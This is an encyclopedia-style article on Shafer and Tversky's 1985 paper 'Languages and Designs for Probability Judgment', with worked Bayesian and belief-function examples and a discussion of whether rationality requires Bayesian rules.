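# Shafer and Tversky's "Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment" (1985)

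## The paper and its view of probability judgment

*Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, by the statistician Glenn Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky, appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1985. It examines how a person can judge, as a number, how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Shafer and Tversky argue that people construct such numbers by comparing their evidence with simple examples, usually games of chance, where everyone agrees what the number should be. They treat rival theories of probability as languages for making the comparison. A person who has chosen a language still needs a plan for attacking the problem, which Shafer and Tversky call a design.

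A subjective probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone's evidence supports a proposition, such as that a defendant is guilty. In the standard Bayesian theory, these numbers obey the same arithmetic as chances in a game, and the central rule is that the probabilities of incompatible propositions add. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing five and a 1/6 chance of showing six, and it cannot show both, so the chance of one or the other is 1/3. By the same rule, if the probability of guilt is 0.7, the probability of innocence is 0.3. For the die, the chance is both the long-run frequency and the rate at which a bettor would break even. A trial happens once and has no known chances behind it, so the meaning of 0.7 is much less clear.

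### How the article came about

In his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer had extended the work of the statistician Arthur Dempster into a theory of "belief functions", an alternative to Bayesian probability in which a person with little evidence either way may give a low degree of belief both to a proposition and to its negation. As Shafer recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he spent most of the academic year 1978–79 at Stanford, where the mathematical psychologist David Krantz introduced him to Tversky. Tversky had made his name by showing, with Daniel Kahneman, how people without training in probability break its rules. He wanted to know whether belief functions described people's behaviour better than Bayesian probabilities did, and whether Shafer meant his rules to describe how people reason or how they should reason.

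Shafer said that his theory could not account for the biases that Tversky and Kahneman had found, and he did not regard either it or the Bayesian theory as a norm. He saw each as a calculus for assessing and combining evidence, which might or might not produce something persuasive in a particular problem.

Krantz and Tversky thought this needed more depth. Both were experts in measurement theory, the mathematical study of scales for measuring psychological magnitudes. If Shafer's theory measured the strength of evidence, it had to use some scale, and one ought to be able to say what that scale was. In Bayesian probability, one compares one's evidence with urns of known composition or coins of known bias, an old idea that Shafer finds in Joseph Bertrand (1889) and Émile Borel (1924). Shafer worked out an answer for belief functions in *Constructive Probability* (1981), a long paper whose basic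 ideas he credits to discussions with Tversky. In it, he also replied to reviewers of his book, especially Peter Williams, who had asked what a "degree of belief" meant if it was not a betting rate.

Shafer and Tversky first presented this work in *Weighing Evidence* (1983), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research. The 1985 article follows the report closely, often word for word, but shortens the discussion of how to judge a finished analysis. It was reprinted in 1988 in *Decision Making*, a volume that grew out of a Harvard conference of June 1983. Shafer and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also included it in *Readings in Uncertain Reasoning* (1990), their collection for the new field of uncertainty in artificial intelligence, and it was reprinted again in 2008.

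### Eggs, chickens and breakfasts

Shafer and Tversky begin by comparing the weighing of evidence to measurement. They propose that someone who weighs evidence is running a mental experiment, in which the mind serves as the pan balance, and that the experiment's design affects the quality of the result. Their example doesn't involve probability. Suppose someone wants to estimate, from what they already know, how many eggs the United States produces each day. They could guess the number of chickens in the country and the number of eggs an average chicken lays in a day. Or they could guess the number of people, the number of eggs an average person eats, and an inflation factor for waste and exports.

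Both routes are arithmetically sound, but most people have no idea how many chickens there are, while they do know roughly how many people there are and what those people have for breakfast. Shafer and Tversky give no figures, but someone who puts the 1985 population at 240 million, guesses that each person eats five eggs a week, and adds a tenth for waste and exports would get about 190 million eggs a day.

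The second design is better because of how the estimator's knowledge is organised, first in memory and then in whatever books and files are within reach. A poultry economist might well do better with the design based on chickens. So a design is good or bad for a particular person, an idea that recurs throughout the article.

The questions should be easy to answer, but the answers also have to combine into something accurate. Shafer and Tversky compare this to land surveying. A surveyor chooses which angles and lengths to measure partly by how precisely the instruments can measure each one, and partly by how well the measurements together determine the plot.

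### Why a theory of probability resembles a language

The number of eggs is a matter of fact, and the question means the same thing whichever route one takes to an answer. In the 1983 report, Shafer and Tversky change the question slightly and ask how probable it is that the country produces more than 100 million eggs a day. But someone who answers "0.9" has to be able to say what that number means, and for this they need a theory of probability.

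Such a theory needs a scale of degrees, which can be numbers or phrases like "fairly probable" and "practically certain". Each degree needs canonical examples, which are imagined situations where people agree that this degree is the right one. For example, if somebody draws a ball blind from an urn with 90 red balls and 10 white ones, everyone will accept 0.9 for red. On the Bayesian reading, saying 0.9 about the eggs means that what one knows about population and breakfasts supports the proposition about as strongly as knowledge of the urn supports "red". The speaker does not claim that a random draw determined the output of American hens, or that the two bodies of evidence are alike in any other way.

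Real evidence is seldom simple enough to compare directly with a canonical example such as a draw from an urn. So the theory also needs a calculus, a set of rules for building complex judgments out of simple ones. The person making the judgment needs a design, which breaks the problem into pieces small enough to compare with the canonical examples one at a time.

The scale is therefore the language's vocabulary, and the calculus is its syntax. The semantics consists of the canonical examples and any psychological device that makes the comparison vivid, such as asking how often things would turn out this way in similar cases. A design is a way of using the language and not part of it, much as an essay plan is not part of English grammar. One language allows many designs for the same problem, so if an analysis goes badly, the fault may lie in the design, and a different design in the same language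 might have done better.

The article compares the Bayesian language with the language of belief functions. In the canonical examples of the Bayesian language, chance generates the truth itself, whereas in those of belief functions, chance determines what a message means or whether it is reliable. A degree of belief of 0.3 therefore has different meanings in the two theories, as Shafer had written in 1981, and a judgment in one may have no direct translation into the other.

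Shafer and Tversky do not believe that any of these theories adequately describes people's intuitive judgments of probability. They do believe that people can learn most of them and use them well, as they learn a foreign language, and that the same person may find different languages better for different problems. Many Bayesians hold that every rational person must follow Bayesian rules, but Shafer and Tversky leave open the possibility that no single language is binding in this way.

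The analogy has a drawback, which Shafer openly accepted in *Constructive Probability*. He wrote that asking why belief functions have the structure they do is like asking why a language has the grammar it does. One can explain how a rule fits with the others, but that doesn't show that a different language would be worse. Showing that, in his view, would take a preponderance of examples in which the best analysis in one language is more insightful than the best in the other. This test is reasonable but slow, and it depends on people agreeing about which analysis is more insightful.

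### Construction instead of elicitation

Shafer and Tversky think that people may well come to a problem with some beliefs, but that the work of judgment gives those beliefs more content and structure and tends to make the initial ones obsolete. They reject the picture suggested by decision analysts' common talk of "eliciting" probabilities, in which the numbers are already in a person's mind and the right question brings them out. In the 1983 report they mock the idea that "some genie in the back of the mind" has already done the work. In the article they use a gentler comparison with a declaration of love, which does not simply report a person's emotions but also helps create the commitment.

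If this is right, a probability judgment depends on accidents of the process that produces it. A person who judges a project's chances by remembering similar projects will get a number that depends on which projects came to mind. Somebody who imagines scenarios will be swayed by the details they happen to dwell on. Shafer also concluded from this in 1981 that it would be silly to argue about whether our unreflective beliefs look more like belief functions or Bayesian probabilities, because those beliefs don't have enough structure to settle it.

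The contrast is sharpest with a report Tversky wrote with Lindley and Brown, *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978; journal version 1979). It deals with stated probabilities that break the laws of probability. One of the three, assessing how another might die, gave 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to any other disease and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These cover every possibility, so the numbers should total 1, but they total 0.95.

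In what they call the internal approach, Lindley and colleagues assume that the person has, "in some sense", a coherent set of probabilities which the elicitation distorts. They treat the stated numbers as noisy readings and estimate the true values behind them, as one estimates a true score from a test result. Suppose somebody directly judges the probability of a major energy crisis to be 0.7. They then consider another event, whose probability is exactly one half, and say 0.5 for a crisis if the event happens and 0.8 if it does not. These answers imply a probability of 0.65. If all the stated numbers are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the indirect figure should get twice the weight of the direct one, because it averages two readings. The reconciled value is (0.7 + 2 × 0.65)/3, or about 0.67, with three times the precision of the direct answer.

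In the internal approach, precision means closeness to the person's true probability. If there is no true probability until the person has constructed one, it is hard to see what the tripled precision refers to. A constructivist would more naturally treat 0.7 and 0.65 as the products of two designs, and take the gap between them as a reason to go back to the evidence behind each.

The earlier paper qualifies its claim with "in some sense" and presents its model as a compromise between assuming that people are coherent and denying it. It also offers an external approach, in which an investigator treats the stated numbers as data and updates their own probabilities, much as one would after reading a barometer. In its most direct form, this approach doesn't require the person who answers to have hidden true values. It does require a coherent investigator, which the paper defends on the grounds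 that coherence has to enter somewhere or the reconciling would never end. So the hidden probabilities of 1978 look more like a working assumption than a doctrine about the mind, and by 1983 Tversky was ready to do without that assumption.

Tversky later gave an empirical reason for the constructive view, writing in a research report that elicitation methods that ought to be equivalent produce systematically different answers. His evidence concerned choices, not probabilities, and a defender of hidden values could still reply that some methods distort more than others. But the more the answer changes with the question, the less of it a hidden value explains.

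Shafer and Tversky's metaphors of surveying and weighing are somewhat strained. A parcel of land has a shape before anyone surveys it, and a sack of flour has a weight before anyone weighs it, but a constructed probability doesn't exist until someone constructs it. The weighing comparison works better if the thing being weighed is the evidence, whose strength one measures against a scale of chances. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because Shafer and Tversky add that designing an analysis usually sharpens one's definition of what the evidence is, and weighing flour has no similar effect.

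### What counts as evidence

Many philosophers use "evidence" to mean a proposition in a formal language. Shafer and Tversky use it in a more everyday sense, to mean the raw material of judgment, such as what one knows about a swimmer's abilities, a memory of how often similar projects were completed, or an argument that two species of early human could not have coexisted. These descriptions refer to a body of evidence without restating it as fact. They think this is appropriate because much of the evidence consists of claims and arguments that nobody would yet accept as fact.

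Shafer and Tversky also distinguish evidence from information. Information consists of answers to questions already asked, so one can measure its quantity by counting the questions it answers. Evidence is a potential for answering questions. It has weight on a particular question, but they think it makes little sense to speak of its quantity.

The evidence for a probability judgment can come from outside a person's head. The person may use paper, books, files and computers, or commission a large randomised survey. Shafer and Tversky see no sharp line between a hunch from memory and a statistical estimate, and they mean the idea of design to cover both.

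### The limits the authors admit

Shafer and Tversky give no formal criteria or general empirical procedure for evaluating designs. The choice of design, they write, "is left to the ingenuity of the user." But they think finding a good design is a researchable problem, and they offer their examples as a first step.

Probability judgments are hard to evaluate partly because there is often no right answer to check them against. Surveyors can test rival methods on plots whose dimensions they already know, but a probability judgment about a single event has no known true value to match. One can read the judgment as a frequency, but then someone has to decide which repetitions to imagine, and that decision is part of the design. Shafer and Tversky therefore conclude that the result of a mental experiment is an argument, open to criticism and counterargument like any other.

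Shafer and Tversky discuss this more fully in the 1983 report. They write that one often cannot assess a design until one has at least partly carried it out, because only then can one see how well one could answer its questions, whether those questions captured insights one already had, and whether the exercise produced new ones. So one ultimately compares finished arguments, more than designs or languages, and evaluates the cogency of the whole process rather than the accuracy of the final number. For the same reason, they decline to say which theory people ought to use. They thought it premature to prescribe a tool before anyone understood how well it worked, and for what.

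This may give up on accuracy a little early. Lindley and colleagues describe a check that needs no true value for any single judgment. If a forecaster uses the scale properly, it should rain on about two thirds of the days given a rain probability of 2/3. One can score a design's results this way when it is applied to many similar cases. The problem of repetitions partly remains, because one still has to choose which judgments to pool, and there may be nothing suitable to pool with a one-off question, such as how many species a set of fossils represents. A critic then has to rely mostly on how cogent the argument is, though a cogent argument can still lead to a bad probability judgment.

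## The Bayesian language, its designs and its claim to bind everyone

A person assigns a Bayesian probability P(A) to a proposition A by comparing their evidence with a game in which chance determines what is true, such as a draw from an urn. This comparison is hard to make when the evidence looks nothing like a game of chance. Shafer and Tversky describe three ways of making it, which they call semantics.

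With the frequency semantics, a person asks how often A turns out true in situations like this one. With the propensity semantics, they build a causal model of the situation and ask how strongly it tends to produce A. With the betting semantics, they ask what odds would make a bet on A feel like a fair bet in a game of chance. Shafer and Tversky treat all three as aids to the imagination, any of which may suit a given problem, though philosophers have long argued about which one probability really means.

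Shafer and Tversky think frequencies and causes work best, though a causal story can be so vivid that people miss its weaknesses. Someone who predicts how long a project will take by imagining everything that could delay it may do worse than someone who asks how long similar projects took. In an anecdote they borrow from Kahneman and Tversky, an expert first asks how often such projects were finished at all, and then how long the finished ones took, because it is easier to search one's memory with one simple question at a time.

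Shafer and Tversky rate betting lowest as a way to weigh evidence. Because one can ask about a bet on anything, the question doesn't direct attention to the evidence. A gambler bets on a team because he thinks it will win, and he doesn't usually learn that he thinks so by looking at his bets. They say there is very little evidence that the prospect of losing money makes people think more carefully, and that people will sometimes lose money in order to report what they believe. They also find that questions about bets make them think about what the opponent knows and how it would feel to lose, though this is only introspection, and a professional gambler might report the opposite. They accept that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from coherent preferences between bets, and deny only that people should therefore start from bets when working out what to believe.

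### Two designs for a swim race

The syntax of the Bayesian language is the ordinary probability calculus. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). If exactly one of the propositions B₁, B₂ and B₃ must be true, the rule of total probability gives

P(A) = P(B₁)P(A | B₁) + P(B₂)P(A | B₂) + P(B₃)P(A | B₃).

Shafer and Tversky apply this to a 1,650-yard race, in a story reconstructed from actual experience. Curt Langley has swum the first 1,000 yards in 9 minutes 25 seconds, about half a minute faster than his previous best pace. He leads his nearest rival, Cowan, whom the woman assessing the race knows only by name, by about 12 yards. She knows Curt as a steady swimmer who seldom starts faster than he can finish. He has probably trained hard, because it is his last year, the championships are near, and a freshman has been overshadowing him. But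 he may have spent his best energy early and be about to slow down, or he may have misjudged his pace and could collapse near the end.

She gives Curt a 0.8 chance of keeping up his pace, 0.15 of slowing down soon and 0.05 of collapsing. Her probabilities that he wins in these cases are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that he wins is therefore

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.87.

This causal design suits her because each question draws on only a small part of what she knows. For example, when she asks whether Curt would still win after slowing down, she can leave aside what she knows about Curt and think about whether Cowan can keep up his pace.

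In another design, the assessor considers Cowan separately. Combining four possibilities for Curt with three for Cowan gives twelve cases, and the assessor judges Curt's chance of winning in each. The threshold is 3% because Cowan would catch Curt without speeding up if Curt slowed by that much.

| | Cowan can speed up (0.10) | Cowan can only maintain his pace (0.70) | Cowan cannot maintain his pace (0.20) |
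|---|---|---|---|
| Curt maintains his pace (0.85) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt slows by less than 3% (0.03) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt slows by 3% or more (0.07) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Curt collapses (0.05) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The numbers for Cowan come from treating him as a random swimmer from the league, where perhaps 20% have to slow down in the second half of such a race and only 10% have the energy to speed up. The design also assumes that Curt's behaviour is independent of Cowan's ability, which seems reasonable because Curt probably trained for the championships and surely doesn't know Cowan well enough to have planned a fast start against him. Multiplying each cell by its row and column probabilities and adding the results gives 0.88.

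Shafer and Tversky think this design makes the evidence about Cowan clearer, but some of the table's cells seem to them "pure speculation". The close agreement between the final answers, 0.87 and 0.88, is also less reassuring because the two designs differ in ways that partly cancel. Curt's chance of keeping up his pace is 0.80 in the causal design and 0.85 in the table. If he slows down without collapsing, his chance of winning is 50% in the causal design and about 35% in the table.

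### Conditioning on new evidence

Both of these are total-evidence designs, because the assessor bases every judgment on everything she knows. In a conditioning design, she builds her probabilities from part of the evidence and then updates them on the rest, often with Bayes's theorem. For two hypotheses B₁ and B₂ and new evidence A, its ratio form is

P(B₁ | A) / P(B₂ | A) = [P(B₁) / P(B₂)] × [P(A | B₁) / P(A | B₂)].

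The last factor is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the new evidence under B₁ divided by its probability under B₂. If B₁ starts out half as probable as B₂, but the new evidence is six times as probable under B₁ as under B₂, B₁ ends up three times as probable as B₂.

The 1968 search for the lost submarine Scorpion is an example of this with evidence that arrived after the experts had set their probabilities. They developed nine scenarios for the disaster and assigned each a probability. They combined these with their uncertainty about the submarine's course, speed and initial position, and used a computer simulation to estimate the probability that the wreck lay in each of about 400 cells of roughly one square mile southwest of the Azores. Ships were to search the most probable cells first, towing cameras, magnetometers and sonars near the bottom. The experts had also judged how likely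 this equipment was to detect the wreck if it was in the cell being searched, so each failure to find it lowered that cell's probability and raised the probabilities of the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell has a 10% chance of holding the wreck and the equipment has an 80% chance of detecting it there. After a failed search, the cell's probability falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If the equipment detects only half of such wrecks, the probability should be about 5%. The experts did overestimate their equipment, a mistake that makes searchers give up on the right cell too soon. The searchers still found Scorpion on October 28.

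Often, though, a person has all the evidence from the start and must deliberately set part of it aside. Shafer and Tversky call this a partitioning design. It can help when one striking fact would otherwise get too much weight, because the person can first judge what the rest of the evidence shows. When the design uses Bayes's theorem, the person needs only likelihood ratios, because they already know what happened. The Scorpion team needed actual probabilities of detection because it had to prepare for either result of a search.

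Shafer and Tversky analyze a murder case with a partitioning design that uses a causal story instead of likelihood ratios. Gracchus is accused of murdering Maevius, whose death brought him money he badly needed. The two seemed to be good friends, but there is some evidence that Gracchus secretly hated Maevius, and he can be violent towards people he thinks have wronged him. The analyst treats the murder itself as the new evidence, and so starts by pretending not to know about it.

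On the remaining evidence, the probability that Gracchus hated Maevius is 0.2. The probability that Gracchus intended to kill Maevius is 0.2 if he hated him and 0.01 if he didn't, which gives an overall probability of 0.048. The probability that someone else intended to kill Maevius is 0.001. A would-be killer with no rival succeeds with probability 0.8. Allowing for the small chance that there were two would-be killers, the probability that Gracchus murdered Maevius is 0.03838, that someone else did is 0.00078, and that nobody did is about 0.96. Maevius was murdered, which rules out the last possibility, so the probability that Gracchus did it becomes 0.03838/(0.03838 + 0.00078), or 0.98.

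The result of 0.98 depends heavily on the judgment that hardly anyone else had a reason to kill Maevius. Raising the probability that someone else intended to kill him to just 0.01 would lower the result to 0.83.

Now suppose that Maevius has only disappeared, after someone saw him walking along a sea cliff. The analyst judges on the total evidence that the probability of murder is 0.95 and keeps the 0.98 from the earlier analysis. The probability that Gracchus murdered him is then 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. Shafer and Tversky call this a Jeffrey design, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

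### How many species of early human?

Shafer and Tversky's most revealing example comes from a 1978 article by Alan Walker and Richard Leakey about fossils from east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. The skulls are of three forms that lived at the same time, between one and two million years ago. Form I has massive jaws and a brain of about 500 cubic centimetres. Form II has a brain of similar size but is more slender. Form III has small jaws and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres, and matches the *Homo erectus* fossils from Java and China. Walker and Leakey wanted to know how many species these forms represented.

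They considered five hypotheses and thought three species most probable. Shafer and Tversky put numbers on this reasoning. They assign a prior probability of 0.75 to a single species, based on a theoretical argument that two human-like species could not coexist once one had acquired culture. The new evidence is the diversity of the skulls and the absence of forms I and II from the Far East, where form III is abundant. For each of these two pieces of evidence, the table shows the likelihood ratio of each hypothesis to the three-species hypothesis.

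| Hypothesis | Prior | Ratio for diversity | Ratio for absence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Two: I and II are male and female, III is separate | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1998 |
| Two: III and II are male and female, I is separate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Two: I and III together, II is separate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Three species | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7993 |

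Multiplying across each row and rescaling the products to add to 1 gives the posteriors. This assumes that the diversity and the absence are independent under each hypothesis. The table in the article's reprint misprints the prior for one species as 0.70. The text gives 0.75, and only 0.75 makes the priors add to 1 and reproduces the published results.

The theoretical argument doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.25. One could divide it equally among the other four hypotheses, or give half to three species and half to the two-species hypotheses together. Shafer and Tversky choose a compromise, but the resulting probability of three species would be 0.67 with the first division and 0.86 with the second.

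In practice, only the first two-species hypothesis competes with three species, so the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio between their priors, which no argument supports. The only evidence behind any of the priors is the theoretical argument about the prior for one species, and that prior hardly affects the answer. Even if one raised it to 0.99 and divided the rest in the article's proportions, three species would still have a posterior probability of 0.78.

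Shafer and Tversky admit that they lack good grounds for some of the priors. They also find the likelihood ratios strained. They wonder whether anyone really judges the difference between forms I and III to be 100 times more likely if they are separate species, or gets the figure in some other way. Still, ratios are easier to judge than absolute probabilities, since nobody could say how likely this much diversity is among three extinct species. With belief functions, the analyst can leave the 0.25 undivided.

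### Must a rational person be a Bayesian?

Among the leading statisticians who held that rationality binds everyone to the Bayesian rules, Shafer names Savage and Dennis Lindley.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage proposed postulates about choice that seem hard for a reasonable person to reject. For example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Someone who would prefer one act to another if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should still prefer that act when they don't know. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his postulates chooses as if they had a single set of additive probabilities and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an act's consequences. Because he derives the probabilities from the postulates instead of assuming that beliefs must be probabilities, someone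 who rejects the conclusion has to say which postulate is wrong.

The sure-loss argument, often called the Dutch book argument, is simpler. Suppose someone believes A to degree 0.5 and not-A to degree 0.3, and will sell a ticket on each at that price. Each ticket pays 1 if its proposition is true. Exactly one ticket will pay, so a customer who buys both for 0.8 gets 1 back, and the seller loses 0.2 whether or not A is true. If the two prices added to more than 1, the customer could guarantee a profit by selling both tickets to that person instead.

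Scoring rules, which Lindley took up in *Reply to Shafer* (1981), support a similar argument without a customer. Suppose each number incurs a penalty equal to its squared distance from 1 if its proposition is true, and from 0 if it is false. Assigning 0.5 to A and 0.3 to not-A then gives a total penalty of 0.34 if A is true and 0.74 if A is false. Assigning 0.6 and 0.4 instead gives a lower penalty in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72.

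These arguments are strong for certain uses of numbers, but each depends on a further premise. The seller loses only by treating a degree of belief as a price for both buying and selling. Someone with the same beliefs could buy the ticket on A for up to 0.5 but sell it only for 0.7 or more, and buy the ticket on not-A for up to 0.3 but sell it only for 0.5 or more. A customer who bought both tickets would then pay at least 1.2 for a certain return of 1. The scoring argument works only if the numbers are forecasts of what is true. Someone who uses 0.3 to report how strongly the evidence supports not-A may not accept that penalty as a test of the report.

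Savage's argument doesn't need a bookmaker, so it is harder to avoid. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argued that it relies heavily on assumptions that experiments had refuted, and that people construct preferences as well as probabilities. Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a "small world", a restricted framework for a decision, as Binmore points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). This limit makes his postulates an awkward basis for a rule about every judgment a person makes, though it doesn't refute them.

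The statistician John Pratt, commenting on Shafer's article, was not persuaded. In the passage Shafer quotes, Pratt calls procedures, decisions or feelings that conflict with subjective expected utility incoherent or "irrational", and thinks that looking for "other rationalities is a waste of time." Pratt states there what he will count as rational, but he gives no reason why another method couldn't help someone reason well.

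Pratt's collaborator Howard Raiffa had a more nuanced position. He had long emphasised that successful Bayesian decision analysis is constructive, and he sometimes preferred the word "prescriptive" to "normative". With David Bell and Tversky, he distinguished three kinds of model by the test each should meet: descriptive models should match people's choices, normative models should give an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and prescriptive models should help people make better decisions.

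Tversky thought the third category, "prescriptive", might meet Shafer's objections, since a theory could help people without being the one ideal of rationality. But according to Shafer, Raiffa used the word only to be realistic about how close a person could come to the Bayesian ideal, which he still considered the only ideal. Tversky agreed with Shafer that rhetoric like Pratt's was excessive, but admitted that when he talked with Raiffa, he agreed with him too.

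Shafer preferred to judge each analysis as an argument, as he and Tversky do in their article. In *Savage Revisited*, he describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a person's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes cogent, but another argument can be better. This view seems right for the hominid analysis, where it would be strange to call someone irrational for refusing to divide the 0.25.

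### When one has to act

Shafer's reply leaves a practical problem, because a person can find two arguments equally cogent and still have to choose between the acts they support. Savage's theory always ranks the acts, but if degrees of belief in A and not-A can add to less than 1, it isn't obvious how to rank them.

The computer scientist Thomas Strat gives an example in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (2013), a paper he had presented in 1989. A carnival wheel has ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10 and one pays $20. The last is hidden, but it pays one of these amounts. The expected payoff is $5.50 if the hidden sector pays $1 and $7.40 if it pays $20. Someone should certainly play if a spin costs $5, but if it costs $6, there isn't enough evidence to decide whether to play.

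Strat proposes judging the probability ρ that the hidden sector holds the best possible amount, assuming that it otherwise holds the worst. The expected payoff is then $5.50 + $1.90ρ, so paying $6 to play is worthwhile if ρ is above about 0.26. Strat suggests setting ρ at zero here, since the operator presumably hid the sector for a reason. A Bayesian has to make an assumption too. Treating the four amounts as equally likely gives an expected payoff of $6.30, while assuming that the hidden sector follows the pattern of the visible ones gives exactly $6.

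A known weakness of equal division is that the best choice can depend on how the possibilities are divided. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) gives the example of an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. Treating the three as equally likely favours one stock. If the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and treats all four cases as equally likely, a different stock comes out best. Other standard rules for choosing under ignorance don't settle which stock to choose, because in the original problem each of the four stocks worth considering is best under at least one of these rules.

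Philippe Smets, a leading advocate of belief functions, proposed using them to weigh evidence and converting them to probabilities when a person has to bet. The conversion divides any undivided belief equally. Smets argued that this avoids sure losses in forced bets. Denœux reports that the method is widely used, but that Paul Snow disputed the claim about sure losses in 1998 and Smets's rebuttal was never published.

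Shafer had tried a different approach in "Constructive Decision Theory", a paper he completed in December 1982 but didn't publish until 2016. He objected to utilities as well as probabilities. Assigning a utility to a new car, for example, involves guessing whether the buyer will lose their licence or become too ill to drive, and a more detailed analysis might not give a consistent value. Shafer therefore replaced utilities with goals, which a person decides to value whatever else happens.

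In the simplest version, an act scores one point for each goal it achieves and loses one for each goal it rules out. Under uncertainty, the score for each goal is the degree of belief that the act will achieve it minus the degree of belief that it won't. If some goals matter more, this difference is multiplied by the goal's weight. Suppose there is one goal, and the degrees of belief are 0.5 that the first act will achieve it and 0.3 that it won't, and 0.4 and 0.1 for the second act. The scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second act ranks higher, although there is less positive evidence that it will succeed. If the degrees of belief are ordinary probabilities, the method gives the same ranking as expected utility.

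With a single goal, this ranking matches the one from Strat's method with ρ set at one half, so half of the uncommitted belief counts as success. Shafer avoided this equal division when weighing the evidence but uses it when he has to act on that evidence. At least the division comes after the person has reported what the evidence supports. The theory also remains largely untested. Denœux and Shenoy, in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), call it intriguing but think it needs much more work before people can apply it as widely as ordinary utility theory.

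## The language of belief functions, its designs and its critics

In the language of belief functions, the chances apply to a message about some question, such as who committed a burglary, rather than to the answer, which need not have chances of its own.

### Messages of uncertain meaning

Shafer and Tversky describe three imaginary sources of such messages. The simplest is a machine that sometimes tells the truth. It has a chance s of being in a mode where it broadcasts only truths, and otherwise its behavior is unpredictable. If it broadcasts E, the message has a chance s of meaning E and a chance 1 − s of meaning nothing new to the listener. This is a good model for a witness whose statement is clear but who may not be reliable.

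Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, gives the example of a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9 and says that a limb fell on his car. If she is reliable, a limb fell. If she isn't, she may still be right by luck. Her testimony therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and 0 that none did. The remaining 0.1 would support the claim that no limb fell only if Betty, when unreliable, always said the opposite of the truth. A Bayesian probability of 0 that no limb fell would mean certainty that one did, but here the 0 means only that Betty's testimony gives no reason to doubt it.

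The second machine broadcasts two messages. It may become unreliable before either one, and it then stays unreliable. Suppose it has a 10% chance of becoming unreliable before the first message and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of becoming unreliable before the second. The first message is that a burglar lives in the house, and the second is that the burglar is the cook. There is a 72% chance that both messages are reliable, an 18% chance that only the first is, and a 10% chance that neither is. Shafer and Tversky recommend this model for an argument with several steps, where each step makes the conclusion more specific but could be wrong.

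The third source, a randomly coded message, covers every other case. Someone picks a code at random from a known list, with known chances, and sends a message in it. The recipient doesn't know which code the sender picked, tries them all, and gets an intelligible message each time. The m-value of a proposition A, written m(A), is the total chance of the codes that make the message mean exactly A. The degree of belief in A is the total chance that the message implies A:

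Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every proposition B that implies A.

In the burglary example, "the cook did it" has an m-value of 0.72 and "someone in the house did it" has an m-value of 0.18. Since the first implies the second, the degree of belief that someone in the house did it is their sum, 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is uncommitted. In their 1983 report, Shafer and Tversky also define the plausibility of A as 1 − Bel(not A), which measures how far the evidence leaves A open. The cook's guilt has a plausibility of 1 because neither message counts against it.

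### Combining two witnesses

In a complicated problem, the analyst assesses each item of evidence separately, because nobody can judge the right m-values from all the evidence at once. The analyst then combines the results with Dempster's rule, which treats the chances behind the different messages as independent. Suppose a second witness, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9 and testifies independently about the car.

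| | Sally reliable (0.9) | Sally unreliable (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Betty reliable (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Betty unreliable (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If both say that a limb fell, the degree of belief that it fell is 0.99, the probability that at least one of them is reliable. If Sally instead says that no limb fell, they can't both be reliable, so the 0.81 is excluded. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total, 0.19, gives a degree of belief of 9/19 that a limb fell and 9/19 that none did, with 1/19 uncommitted. For witnesses with reliabilities s₁ and s₂, the degree of belief in their claim is s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂ when they agree. When they contradict each other, the degree of belief in the first witness's claim is s₁(1 − s₂)/(1 − s₁s₂).

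The same steps combine any two belief functions. One multiplies each m-value from the first by each from the second and assigns the product to the conjunction of the two propositions. One then discards the products where the propositions contradict each other and rescales the rest to add to 1. George Hooper used the rule for agreeing witnesses in 1699, more than sixty years before Bayes's essay on probability appeared.

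The rule takes account of how improbable a report is only if the analyst enters that improbability as evidence. If Betty says that a meteorite hit the car, her testimony alone still gives a degree of belief of 0.9. If the analyst's general knowledge supports "no meteorite" to degree 0.999, combining this with her testimony lowers the degree of belief in the meteorite to about 0.01. That is a sensible answer, but the analyst must remember to include the general knowledge, whereas Bayes's theorem requires a prior probability.

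### The swim race and the fossils again

A belief-function design splits up the evidence itself, whereas a Bayesian design mostly splits a problem into questions. For the swim race, Shafer and Tversky reinterpret the earlier numbers. They treat what the assessor knows about Curt as being like a message with an 85% chance of meaning that he will maintain his pace. They interpret the numbers for Curt's other possibilities, and those for Cowan, in the same way.

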